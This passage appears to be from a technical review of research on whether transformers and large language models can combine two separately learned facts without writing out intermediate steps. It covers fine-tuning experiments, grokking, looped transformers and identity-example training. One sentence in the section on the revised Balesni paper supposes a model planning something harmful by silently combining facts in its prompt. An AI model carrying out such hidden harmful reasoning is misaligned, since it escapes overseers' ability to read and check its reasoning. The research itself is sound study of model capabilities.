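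Zhu and colleagues put "deduce" in quotation marks when they describe this result, and they attribute the success to patterns in the names. The answer to every question with ⇒ is the token C followed by the label in the prompt. A network can learn this pattern from the complete families and copy the label 7 without using either link through B7. Repeating the experiment without those two links would show whether they contribute.

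The shared token helps because it identifies the right family. In the other tests with names of two or three tokens, different entities could also share tokens, but those tokens didn't identify the family, and the networks still failed. Real names can contain similar clues, since parents, children and grandchildren often share a surname. A model might therefore guess part of a grandchild's name correctly without knowing who the grandchild's parent is.

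## Composing newly taught facts in large language models

Zhu and colleagues trained their networks on only a few hundred artificial sentences. A large language model has already learned from pretraining what a spouse is and that people are born in cities, and its pretraining text probably contained many sentences that combine two facts. Balesni and colleagues tested whether such a model could answer a two-hop question without chain of thought after fine-tuning had taught it both links.

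### Fictional couples and their birthplaces

The researchers invented 693 triples, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth (for example, Russ, Hay and Showing). For 450 triples, the training data included both links and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the two links, always in separate documents, and the two-hop questions were kept for the test. Each question came in 30 wordings, which gave 68,580 training examples.

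Training on the 450 complete triples, like training on the complete families in Zhu and colleagues' data, favors learning a general method over memorizing answers.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the individual facts and did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but they scored at chance when they had to answer directly. With written reasoning, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works.

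For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also compared the loss on the correct city with the loss on a random answer to another test question. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training. Learning that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing did not make Showing more likely than any other city in the test.

The researchers then removed some examples from Llama's training data. Its direct answers stayed at chance whether the data included two-hop examples or only single links. Without the examples of written reasoning, it became much worse at answering with chain of thought. Knowing both links was therefore not enough for reliable chain of thought, and the model benefited from seeing how to split this kind of question into steps.

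### Two attempts to help the network

Ordinary training might store the two links in the wrong order for a direct answer. To prevent this, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 in stages and let only certain layers change at each stage, so that the first links were stored in earlier layers than the second. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also harmed the model's recall of single links and its written reasoning, so a less harmful way of controlling the order might have worked better.

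The other intervention rewarded the network for representing the bridge entity internally while it read the two-hop question. The researchers added a second term to the usual loss:

L = L_LM + c × L_aux

L_LM is the next-token loss, L_aux measures how badly an internal vector represents the bridge, and c sets the weight of L_aux. One version of L_aux applies the model's output matrix to the internal vector and rewards a high probability for "Hay". The other rewards the vector for pointing in the same direction as Hay's input embedding.

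Neither version improved the direct answers. The extra loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed close to chance on the test questions. The network had apparently memorized which bridge went with which training question. Since it never learned to represent Hay when it read a new question about Russ, the experiment didn't test whether it could complete the composition by using that representation to find Showing.

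Balesni and colleagues also note that the extra term rewards the network only for finding the bridge, not for using it in a second lookup. A loss that rewarded both would require second derivatives, which are hard to compute when training a large model across many processors.

### Both facts in one document or one prompt

Llama's accuracy on direct answers rose above chance when the two links for each triple appeared in the same training document, with the spouse before the birthplace. Adding a few remarks about the couple's heights and hobbies between the links made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples reduced accuracy, and with ten other couples it fell to chance, although the loss still showed that the model had learned something.

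Balesni and colleagues count this as successful composition, but their own explanation suggests that the model may have learned a direct association between Russ and Showing without retrieving Hay's birthplace. Training on such a document can directly raise the score of Showing given Russ, just as "Ann → Ben → Cat" does for Cat given Ann in the one-layer model. The effect of the extra couples also fits this explanation, since each additional name is another possible partner for Showing.

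In another test, the researchers put the facts in the prompt without fine-tuning the model. The prompt contained both links for Russ and for ten other people, in random order. Llama didn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights this time, and it again answered above chance without writing the bridge.

Even composing facts given in the prompt is not automatic. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Models with up to 8 billion weights, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B is no larger than the biggest of these models, so its success with facts in the prompt probably depends on what it learned in training, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

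### One new fact and one old fact

Balesni and colleagues next taught Llama 3 only the first link and relied on its pretraining for the second. For example, they taught it that the favorite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. Llama could have learned from pretraining who created Scala, so they could ask it who created Nadia's favorite language. They made 17 datasets of about 20 new facts each and asked 63 kinds of two-hop question.

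Llama learned over 99% of the new facts and recalled about 65% of the old ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with almost none when both facts were new. A correct answer normally requires the old fact, so the highest score it could have reached was roughly 65%. It therefore composed about three in ten of the pairs for which it could recall both facts. Results varied widely between kinds of question. In preliminary experiments, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases didn't explain why composing a new fact with an old one worked better than composing two new ones.

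Balesni and colleagues regard this as definitive evidence of latent composition, because no text could have linked a fictional person to the answer. Names might give away a few answers, since Virtanen is a Finnish surname and one of the paper's example bridges is Finland as a country of birth. But a surname doesn't help a model guess someone's favorite programming language, and the researchers used many kinds of bridge.

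The first version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (November 2024), didn't include this experiment and suggested that language models lack any general ability to compose facts without writing them out. The 20% score contradicts that, which is presumably why the November 2025 version has a more cautious title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The revised paper warns that models that fail in one experimental setup may still succeed in another. It also points out that a model planning something harmful might have the relevant facts in its prompt, where they are easier to combine than trivia stored in its weights.

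### Hay as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't combine the new facts "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" because Hay has a different role in each. In the first, Hay is the output, and training adjusts the network so that its final vector gives the token "Hay" a high logit. In the second, Hay is an input, and training adjusts how the network responds to vectors built from Hay's input embedding. The loss doesn't require the two kinds of vector to be alike. To answer directly where Russ's spouse was born, the network has to use the kind of vector that produces "Hay" as an output, but it has only learned to retrieve the birthplace from vectors built from Hay's input embedding.

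Writing "Hay" solves this problem because the model then receives Hay as an input again. A direct association between Russ and Showing avoids the problem. Wang and Sun suspect that a similar mismatch causes the reversal curse.

The hypothesis doesn't by itself explain the success with Scala, which was also only an output in the new facts. Balesni and colleagues leave that question open. A plausible explanation is that Scala appeared many times in pretraining, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, so the model had already learned to connect the two roles. The person Hay, by contrast, appeared in only two facts.

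Zhang and Chen (2026) provide some support for the hypothesis in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They used looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once, and passed the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding. They tested models on questions whose bridge entities had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of these questions, while two of the three new designs answered nearly all of them when trained to predict only the answers. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy rose and then declined, although the model could still recall both facts. Giving the second lookup a familiar input therefore seems to help, but may not be enough. Other researchers have tested the hypothesis by training on identity examples, which use the same entity as both input and output.

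Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that the failure occurs because fine-tuning writes the new fact near the output, while the second lookup reads the bridge in the middle layers. A model taught that Lena Hart is now a citizen of a different country can name that country, but when asked directly for her country's head of state, it gives the old country's. Shi reports that a method designed to write facts in the form the second lookup reads overcomes the failure, including on Balesni and colleagues' benchmark. If so, the failure comes from the usual way of teaching models new facts, not from a fixed limit of the transformer.

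### What pretraining has already built

Balesni and colleagues took the idea of combining a new fact with an old one from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). In one experiment, Feng and colleagues taught OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion weights, that John Doe lives in Tokyo. The model could then infer that people in his city speak Japanese.

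Feng and colleagues propose that three groups of components work together to answer such questions. Upstream components detect John Doe in the prompt and produce a query about him. Informative components store the new fact in weights that fine-tuning has changed, and output Tokyo when they receive the query. Downstream components then map Tokyo to Japanese. Pretraining already builds the upstream and downstream components, so fine-tuning only has to store the new fact where they can use it.

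The new fact can also be the second link. After learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model could often identify the mayor of the city that contains a particular temple. To find out where the model stored the facts it used, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it again with some of its 32 layers frozen. The table shows the average rank of the correct two-hop answer among the possible answers, where 0 means it always came first.

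| Frozen layers | New fact is the first link | New fact is the second link |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model still recalled every new fact perfectly when either the first 24 or the last 8 layers were frozen. But it needed changes in the earlier layers to use a fact as the first link and changes in the last layers to use it as the second. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both, in effect storing the fact twice. It may therefore already have put usable copies in the right places, which could explain why Balesni and colleagues gained so little by forcing facts into a particular order. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also describes two routes a model uses to retrieve a fine-tuned fact, one while it processes the entity's name and one at the last position before the answer.

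Feng and colleagues suggest that downstream components form when a model has already learned a fact and is then trained on a statement that follows from it. The model can lower its loss by learning to derive the statement from the fact. If it is trained on the statement before it has learned the fact, it can only memorize the statement.

To test this, they assigned a random animal to each of a set of cities and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". Models learned the same facts and implications in different orders, then learned "dax" facts about new people. Models that had seen the facts first, or mixed with the implications, were much better at inferring the new people's animals than those that had seen the implications first. The result held in four model families. Models that had seen the implications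 first still made some progress, so the proposed mechanism isn't the only one.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues took a model that had learned the facts and then the implications, and isolated the weight changes from the second stage. They added these changes to a copy that had learned a different set of facts:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

W_F are the weights after learning the original facts, W_F′ are the weights after learning the different facts, and W_F,Impl are the weights after learning the original facts and then their implications. After the transfer, the average rank of the correct implications of the different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Weight changes from training on the implications alone improved it only to 8.38. The transferred weights therefore contained something close to a general step from city to animal. They also carried over some of the original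 implications, so the model had partly memorized those.

This account explains why one new fact can combine with one old fact, but it leaves open why, in the case of Russ and Hay, training on 450 complete triples didn't give Llama a downstream step that also worked for Hay. An important difference is that Feng and colleagues tested new people with the same cities, so the step from Tokyo to the tiger had already appeared in the implications for other people. In Balesni and colleagues' test, no two-hop example had used the link from Hay to Showing. The model had to compose two links that were both new to composition, which Feng and colleagues didn't test.

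### People who never appear in a two-hop sentence

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled this kind of exposure from the start of pretraining. They invented 100,000 people and gave each six attributes, including a birthday and a birthplace, plus one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group.

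The researchers then pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights from scratch on biographies of everyone. For one half, the exposed people, they added other text in nine formats. Some sentences stated two-hop facts and named the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", while others left out the bridge's name. Some formats gave the same information as structured records instead of sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out half. The table gives direct accuracy on two-hop questions, in percent, for five of the nine formats.

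| Text added about exposed people | Exposed | Held out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Records of single facts | 1 | 1 |
| Two-hop sentences that name the bridge | 2 | 2 |
| Two-hop sentences without the bridge | 54 | 1 |
| Two-hop records without the bridge | 71 | 1 |
| Two-hop sentences and records, with and without the bridge | 76 | 1 |

Without any added text, the models answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions. None of the nine formats raised two-hop accuracy above 2% for held-out people. A model of the same size with a Llama-style architecture showed a similar pattern. Some formats reduced recall of single facts about held-out people, to as low as 37%, but that doesn't explain the failure, because the models got the two-hop question wrong even when they answered both single-hop questions correctly.

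The scores for exposed people are weak evidence of composition. Fine-tuning excluded these people's two-hop questions, but the pretraining text included two-hop statements about them. A model trained on "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can memorize the answer as a single fact about Marcus. The results suggest that this happened. In the best format, accuracy was 76% overall but 60% on questions for which the model had learned both links. If the model were composing the links, its accuracy should have been higher on those questions. Accuracy on three-hop questions never exceeded 2%, and Karmim and colleagues themselves suspect that the added text taught associations specific to each person.

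Karmim and colleagues conclude that models must encounter people in compositional contexts during pretraining before they can compose facts about them. Nadia is a counterexample to the broadest reading of this claim, because she never appeared in Llama's pretraining. Perhaps only the bridge, or the link from the bridge to the answer, must appear in such contexts. Their experiment can't settle this, because they excluded the held-out people from all three positions in two-hop sentences.

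### Whether fine-tuned facts are different

One objection to Balesni and colleagues' main experiment is that fine-tuning may not store facts the way pretraining does. If so, the failure with Russ and Hay would be weak evidence about facts learned in pretraining. The researchers reply that training on 30 wordings of each fact should teach the fact itself and not just a sentence, that the models could use the facts in written reasoning, and that the reversal curse affects both pretrained and fine-tuned facts.

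These points show that the models learned the facts, but not that they stored them in a form they could compose directly. Feng and colleagues' frozen models recalled new facts perfectly but couldn't use them in one of the two positions.

The results for the held-out people are a stronger reply, because GPT-2 learned both of their links during pretraining and still couldn't combine them. A model may not even be able to answer single-hop questions about facts it memorized in pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which introduced the biographies that Karmim and colleagues extended, describes models that memorized their training text with over 99% accuracy but, after fine-tuning on questions about half the people, could answer almost no questions about the other half. Models pretrained on more varied biographies answered more of these questions.

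But a small model trained on invented biographies has little in common with Llama 3, which saw Scala in many different contexts during pretraining. The objection is more convincing if it is about this variety rather than the stage of training. Fine-tuned facts can be used in latent composition, as the Nadia and John Doe cases both show, but they may lack a bridge entity that the model already knows how to use as both an answer and a subject.

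Researchers also disagree somewhat about where fine-tuning stores facts. Shi places them near the output, while Feng and colleagues found usable copies in earlier layers too. The difference may arise because the model already had a country for Lena Hart, which its middle layers continued to supply, but had no earlier city to replace for John Doe.

A more direct test would teach the model many other facts about Hay, some with Hay as the answer and some with Hay as the subject, before asking about Russ. Balesni and colleagues always used two single-hop facts per bridge entity and at most one two-hop fact. They acknowledge that this ratio of two-hop to single-hop facts may have been too low for the models to learn to compose, since the ratio affects whether small transformers learn to do so through grokking.

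## When deeper transformers learn to compose facts

To answer "Ann ⇒" directly, a network needs the link from Ben to Cat in a later layer than the link from Ann to Ben, and training on the two links separately doesn't ensure that order. The one-layer model has no later layer, and the 24-layer networks that Zhu and colleagues trained didn't learn to use theirs. Other small transformers have learned to compose facts, given different data and much longer training. The questions they can answer depend largely on where they store each fact.

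### A late rise in accuracy

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 facts, each linking it to another entity by one of 200 relations. The model was trained on every fact individually (one-hop) and on two-hop examples, where it had to follow two relations from a starting entity to a final one without being given the bridge entity between them. The researchers built the two-hop examples from only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the other 5%, the isolated facts, only on their own.

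In one run, the training data included 273,600 two-hop examples built from 38,000 facts, or 7.2 examples per fact. These were roughly 38% of the two-hop questions those facts allow. After about 14,000 updates, the model got over 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on new questions built from the same facts had not risen above 9.2%. Accuracy on the new questions approached 100% after about 50 times as many updates. This is an example of grokking, in which a model generalizes only long after it has fitted its training data.

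The model never learned to answer questions built from two isolated facts, even after 2 million updates. These questions test out-of-distribution composition, which means composing facts that were not used in any two-hop training example.

The delay depended on the number of two-hop examples per one-hop fact. With 18 examples per fact, which is about 95% of all possible questions, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities without changing this ratio didn't shorten the delay. Larger models needed fewer updates but otherwise behaved the same way.

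By the same measure, Zhu and colleagues' main experiment had only 0.5 two-hop examples per fact (140 examples built from 280 links), and so did Balesni and colleagues' experiment with fictional couples. A higher ratio might not have changed their results, because their held-out questions used links that had never appeared in a two-hop example, and Wang and colleagues' model failed on such questions at every ratio.

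### Where the model stores each fact

To find out how the trained model composed facts, Wang and colleagues changed one token in a question so that the model gave a different answer. They then copied an internal vector from that run into a run on the original question. If this changed the original answer, the answer depended on that vector. They also used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to internal vectors, to see which token scored highest for each one.

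The model's layers below about layer 5 found the bridge entity and held it at the position of the first relation, and the layers above combined it with the second relation to find the answer. Researchers call such a pathway a circuit. The bridge was already readable when the model had just fitted its training data, but it had little effect on the answer until accuracy on new questions began to rise. The model probably memorized the two-hop examples first and learned the second lookup later.

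Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the model has to store. Suppose there are N one-hop facts and φ two-hop examples for each:

entries needed to memorize = N + φN

entries needed to compose ≤ 2N

Composing takes up to 2N entries because the lower layers store every fact and the upper layers store a second copy of the facts used as second links. With φ = 7.2, memorizing takes 8.2N. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, favors the solution that needs less storage. This explanation fits the finding that dataset size made no difference, since both storage requirements are proportional to N. Stronger weight decay also made the rise come sooner, as expected under this explanation.

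The same account explains why the model failed on isolated facts. The model still found the right bridge for these questions. But no training example had required the next fact in the upper layers, so the model had stored it only in the lower ones.

A useful check is a task in which a model of the same kind compared the ages of two entities. The model could look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. After long training, it also compared entities correctly when both ages were isolated facts.

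Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two positions in the chain separately. Their model eventually learned to answer questions that began with an isolated fact and ended with a familiar one, but it never learned to answer questions that ended with an isolated fact. In another test, they kept certain facts out of the second position in every two-hop example. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, but could still use them first.

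Ye and colleagues also trained a model on two-hop examples without any one-hop facts. It still learned to answer new two-hop questions, though more slowly. The upper copy of a fact therefore seems to come from two-hop examples that use it, not from the sentence that states it. The model can combine two familiar facts in a new way, but only if its training included examples that use the second fact as the second hop.

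Their results also show why decoding the bridge from a model's hidden states is weak evidence that the model is composing facts. While their model was still only memorizing, the logit lens recovered the bridge for 92.1% of questions that began with a familiar fact. Interventions gave stronger evidence. Once the model could compose, copying the bridge's vector from one question into another often made the model answer the second question as if it were about the copied entity.

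### Counting the copies

If direct answers require two copies of each fact, a model of a given size should be able to learn fewer facts when it answers directly than when it writes out its reasoning. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, relying on an earlier estimate that a well-trained transformer can memorize about 2 bits of information per weight.

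They invented up to 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people and four properties such as a birth city. In a dataset of 10,000 people, it takes 13.3 bits to specify one of them, so a person's 17 relations take about 226 bits. The person's own name takes another 38.5 bits. Leaving the four properties aside, this gives the following requirements:

| What the model stores | Bits per person | Weights needed for 10,000 people |
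|---|---:|---:|
| One copy of each fact | 264 | 1.3 million |
| Two copies of each fact | 490 | 2.5 million |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 3,879 | 19 million |

The researchers trained models with 250,000 to 15 million weights. When the models answered directly, the amount they learned matched storing two copies of the facts far better than it matched either alternative. With chain of thought, they learned more than they could have if they stored two copies, and came close to the limit for one copy. This is expected if writing the bridge lets the model use the same stored facts for both lookups.

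The measurement is indirect and assumes that models store 2 bits per weight, but the researchers' models stored only about 1.6 on one-hop questions. The results for direct answers also followed the predicted limit only roughly. When the researchers trained linear classifiers to read the bridge from the models' internal vectors, they found no clear difference between models that composed and models that memorized.

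How the models generalized is better evidence. Without chain of thought, they answered a new question only if each of its two facts had appeared in training in the position where the question needed it. Johnston and colleagues found this for both positions. Ye and colleagues agree about the second position, but found that isolated facts can come to work as first links. The difference may be because Johnston and colleagues' models were close to the limit of what they could store.

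### Three and four hops

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models to answer questions with two, three and four hops. They arranged the entities in five levels, and every fact led from one level to the next. Every question started at the bottom level, so each fact always came at the same hop and a model needed to store only one copy of it.

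Each extra hop still required many more training questions. The table gives the smallest number that brought accuracy on new questions above 80%. For two hops, the researchers tried only one number of questions, so fewer might also have worked.

| Entities | Relations | Hops | Training questions | Share of possible questions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 10 | 2 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 250 | 10 | 3 | 20,000 | 40% |
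| 250 | 10 | 4 | 80,000 | 16% |
| 500 | 20 | 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 500 | 20 | 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 500 | 20 | 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

On the larger dataset, accuracy on new four-hop questions jumped from 6.3% to 100% when the training set grew from 1 million to 2 million questions. Yao and colleagues describe the growth in required training data as exponential, which fits the results, but three points per dataset are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The share of possible questions that a model had to see fell with each added hop, so the models learned to generalize and didn't just memorize more.

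Multi-hop questions require so much training data mainly because there are many ways to combine relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 combinations for two hops and 160,000 for four. In an experiment that allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 examples were enough for four-hop questions.

The order of training also matters. Models that started with two-hop questions and moved on to harder ones needed only 100,000 four-hop questions. Mixing easy and hard questions from the start helped much less. In a realistic body of text, simple combinations of facts are presumably more common than long ones, so extra hops might require less additional data than the table suggests, though they would still require some.

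Inside a four-hop model, the lookups followed one another through the layers. Changing the first bridge entity mattered most in layer 1 and changing the next one mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, with later entities affecting deeper layers. Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers, L, must grow with the number of hops, k:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits in each stored number, d is the length of the internal vectors and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on the starting entity, and it covers only the hardest sets of relations. The bound is extremely weak in practice. With 16-bit numbers, 768 dimensions and 12 heads, it requires only one layer for every 1.2 million hops, so it doesn't explain why the trained model used a layer or two per hop.

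### Reusing the same layers

In a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, the output of one loop through the layers becomes the input to the next:

h(r + 1) = f(h(r))

Here h(r) is the set of internal vectors after r loops, and f is the stack of layers, which has the same weights in every loop. If the first loop finds Ben, the second can start at the bottom of the stack with Ben already in the vectors. It can then use the stored link that answers "Ben →", so the model doesn't need another copy of it in a higher layer.

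Wang and colleagues tried a simple version of this, giving the upper four layers of their model the same weights as the lower four. The model began to answer questions about isolated facts, but this took much longer than learning to answer questions about familiar ones.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea more thoroughly with a dataset of the same size and the same 95% to 5% split. Without loops, neither a four-layer model nor an eight-layer model, which does as much computation as four layers looped twice, learned to compose isolated facts. The looped models learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the data with two loops and about 2,000 with four. They first memorized the training examples, then learned to answer new questions about familiar facts, and finally composed isolated facts.

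Looping also lets a model follow longer chains than it saw in training. A model trained with eight loops on questions of up to 12 hops could answer questions of up to 19 hops when it ran more loops at test time. But too many loops made the answers worse because the correct entity's lead over its closest competitor shrank.

In an earlier result, some of the models seemed to answer 80-hop questions. But when Kohli and colleagues intervened on the internal vectors for a 60-hop question, they found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. In a random network of facts, different starting points can lead to the same entity, so the last few relations in a long chain may be enough to determine the answer. They then removed this shortcut by rebuilding the data so that no relation led from two entities to the same one. The results for 12 to 19 hops come from the rebuilt data.

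In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that looping doesn't always solve the problem. They used two groups of 500 entities with no facts in common and gave the model two-hop examples about only one group. Their two-loop model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that group but only 8.3% of those about the other.

After the first loop, the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 in both groups. But the bridge's vector pointed in a rather different direction from the same entity's input embedding. The cosine similarity, which would be 1 for identical directions, was 0.33 in the group with two-hop examples and 0.27 in the other. The researchers then moved the vector towards the embedding between the two loops, without retraining the model:

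new vector = (1 − α) × old vector + α × embedding of the most likely bridge

Accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and accuracy on both groups approached 100% with α at about 0.5. The model had already stored the facts it needed for the second lookup, but couldn't reliably retrieve them from the vector that the first loop produced.

This is strong evidence for Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that Hay as an output and Hay as an input take different forms inside a network. It may also explain why they gained so little by forcing second links into later layers. The link from Hay to Showing could have been in the right layers but responded only to Hay's input embedding. Fu and colleagues then built a looped model that adds an input embedding between loops, and it reached near-perfect accuracy with much less training. The added embedding does part of what writing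 "Ben" does in a chain of thought.

Fu and colleagues call their test more challenging than Kohli and colleagues' because it leaves a much larger share of the facts out of the two-hop examples and keeps the two groups of entities separate. This may partly explain their model's lower score. Their training data also had only 2 two-hop examples per fact, compared with 7.2 for Kohli and colleagues, and they trained for 3,000 passes, while Kohli and colleagues' two-loop model needed about 7,000. More examples or longer training might have closed some of the gap without changing the vectors.

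### Whether grokking builds the circuit

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, dispute the idea, suggested by the late rise in accuracy, that long training teaches a model to compose. They trained a transformer with shared layers on data like Wang and colleagues'. It fitted the training examples after about 100,000 updates. Over the next 200,000, the bridge became readable in questions about isolated facts, but the model's answers to them stabilized only after about a million updates.

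The researchers then added two-hop examples that paired each isolated fact with a familiar one, in both positions. The model answered the test questions within 300,000 updates, and the bridge was readable whenever its answer was correct. When both models later learned new facts, the one given the extra examples used them as well as the one that had trained for much longer. The circuit forms early for familiar facts, He and colleagues conclude, and long training gradually brings the isolated ones into it.

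With the extra examples, the facts being tested are no longer isolated. The experiment therefore shows that suitable data can replace long training, but not that a model can learn to compose isolated facts quickly. Wang and colleagues' run with 18 examples per fact also suggests that data can replace long training, since it reached high accuracy with almost no delay. For isolated facts, He and colleagues studied the late rise in a model with shared layers, whereas Wang and colleagues traced the late rise for familiar facts in an ordinary model. The second lookup could still form late in ordinary transformers.

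A late rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to compose. When He and colleagues added the isolated facts only as second links, accuracy still rose late, but the bridge was no longer readable in the middle layers. The model was also worse at combining new facts with old ones, which suggests that it had learned something narrower. The lack of a readable bridge isn't conclusive on its own, because Johnston and colleagues couldn't find one in models that did generalize.

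Even the models with a readable bridge had trouble with new facts. He and colleagues fine-tuned them on 2,000 additional one-hop facts, along with some of the original data. The models could use a new fact as the first link almost immediately, but when it was the second link, they found the right bridge and not the answer. Since these models share their layers, the missing second copy can't fully explain this failure. A mismatch like the one Fu and colleagues corrected is a plausible cause, though nobody appears to have tried that correction on newly taught facts.

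### Isolated facts in the second position

Ordinary transformers can also learn to compose isolated facts if the training text presents those facts differently. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, a two-hop question consisted of an entity followed by two relations, and the model represented the bridge at the second position. The entity in a one-hop fact normally comes first. The researchers therefore also trained the model on a copy of every fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the entity to the second position, where the model represents the bridge in a two-hop question.

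The experiment used an eight-layer GPT-2 model, 200 entities and 20 relations, with 12.6 two-hop examples per familiar fact. None of these examples included an isolated fact. Without the shifted facts, the model's accuracy on questions about isolated facts stayed near zero, but with them it eventually reached 100%.

Removing parts of the training data showed which parts the model needed. The model failed on the isolated facts when only those facts appeared in the shifted format. It partly succeeded when all the familiar facts but only some of the isolated ones appeared in that format. Without any two-hop examples, it couldn't compose even the familiar facts.

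The researchers suggest that the shared format connects the two groups of facts. Two-hop examples teach the model to use familiar facts in the second position, and it can then use the isolated facts the same way. If so, the upper layers should contain the isolated facts too, but the researchers measured only accuracy, not where the model stored the facts.

On a larger dataset, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on isolated facts rose but had not reached 100% when training ended. The method also depends on every question having the same short form. In ordinary text, the bridge has no fixed position, so a placeholder couldn't line up each fact in the same way. Still, the result shows that a transformer can compose isolated facts without reusing its layers.

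### Conditions for composing Ann and Cat

No model in these experiments learned to go from A to C just by training on the two links. The models also needed many two-hop examples, enough to make composing more efficient than memorizing, and they often had to train long after they had fitted those examples.

An ordinary transformer also needs training in which the link from Ben to Cat comes second. If Abe is Ben's other parent, "Abe ⇒ Cat" would provide this, and "Ann → Ben" might then be enough for the model to answer "Ann ⇒". Showing the model "Ben → Cat" in the shifted format is an alternative, at least with short artificial sentences. A network that reuses its layers can instead learn from two-hop examples about other families, as long as its second lookup works with Ben in the form that the first lookup produces.

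Zhu and colleagues' held-out triples met none of these conditions, and neither did Russ, Hay and Showing. Given the later experiments, we would expect both failures, even in networks with dozens of layers. Composition should work better for well-known facts. People write about the birthplaces and spouses of famous people in many indirect ways, so a large language model has probably seen many of those facts as second links during pretraining.

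## Training on identity examples

An identity example is a training sentence that maps an entity to itself, such as "The name of Hay is Hay". Papers call a set of these sentences an identity bridge. An identity example requires a network to connect Hay as an input with Hay as an output. The facts "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" don't require this connection, because Hay is only an output in the first and only an input in the second. Identity examples contain no new facts, but after training on them, some models can combine facts they have seen only separately, and some can recall facts in the reverse order.

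### A direct link from Russ to Showing

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* introduced the method. Its main training data include single facts and identity examples but no two-hop examples. For Russ, the model would train on "Russ spouse Hay", "Hay birthplace Showing" and "Hay Hay", predicting the last word each time. The test is whether it completes "Russ spouse birthplace" with "Showing".

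The theory uses an embedding-and-MLP model, which is a one-layer transformer that gives every input token equal attention. It adds the embeddings of the input tokens and multiplies the sum by an output matrix:

logits = (E(x₁) + E(x₂) + … + E(xₛ)) × W_proj

This is the same as giving each input token its own row of scores and adding the rows. For the test question, the score of Showing is

W(Russ, Showing) + W(spouse, Showing) + W(birthplace, Showing).

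The two relation tokens favor a type of answer, a person or a city, but no particular city. Russ's row therefore has to rank Showing above the other cities. The model can't use Hay because it has no second lookup, so it needs a direct association between Russ and Showing to succeed.

No training sentence asks for that association. It arises because gradient descent tends toward weights with a small nuclear norm, as in the experiment on people who share a city and a language, and a small nuclear norm favors rows with a shared pattern. The second fact requires Hay's row to support Showing. The identity example requires it to support Hay even more, since "Hay" alone has to produce Hay. The first fact requires Russ's row to support Hay. Leaving out the relation tokens and some constant offsets, a construction in the proof has these values:

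| Input | Score for Hay | Score for Showing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hay | 2 | 1 |
| Russ | 1 | 0.5 |

If Russ's score for Showing were 0, the nuclear norm of this matrix would be 2.83. If the score is 0.5, his row is half of Hay's and the norm falls to 2.5. Without the identity example, Hay's row would need to support only Showing and Russ's row only Hay, so the rows would have no pattern in common.

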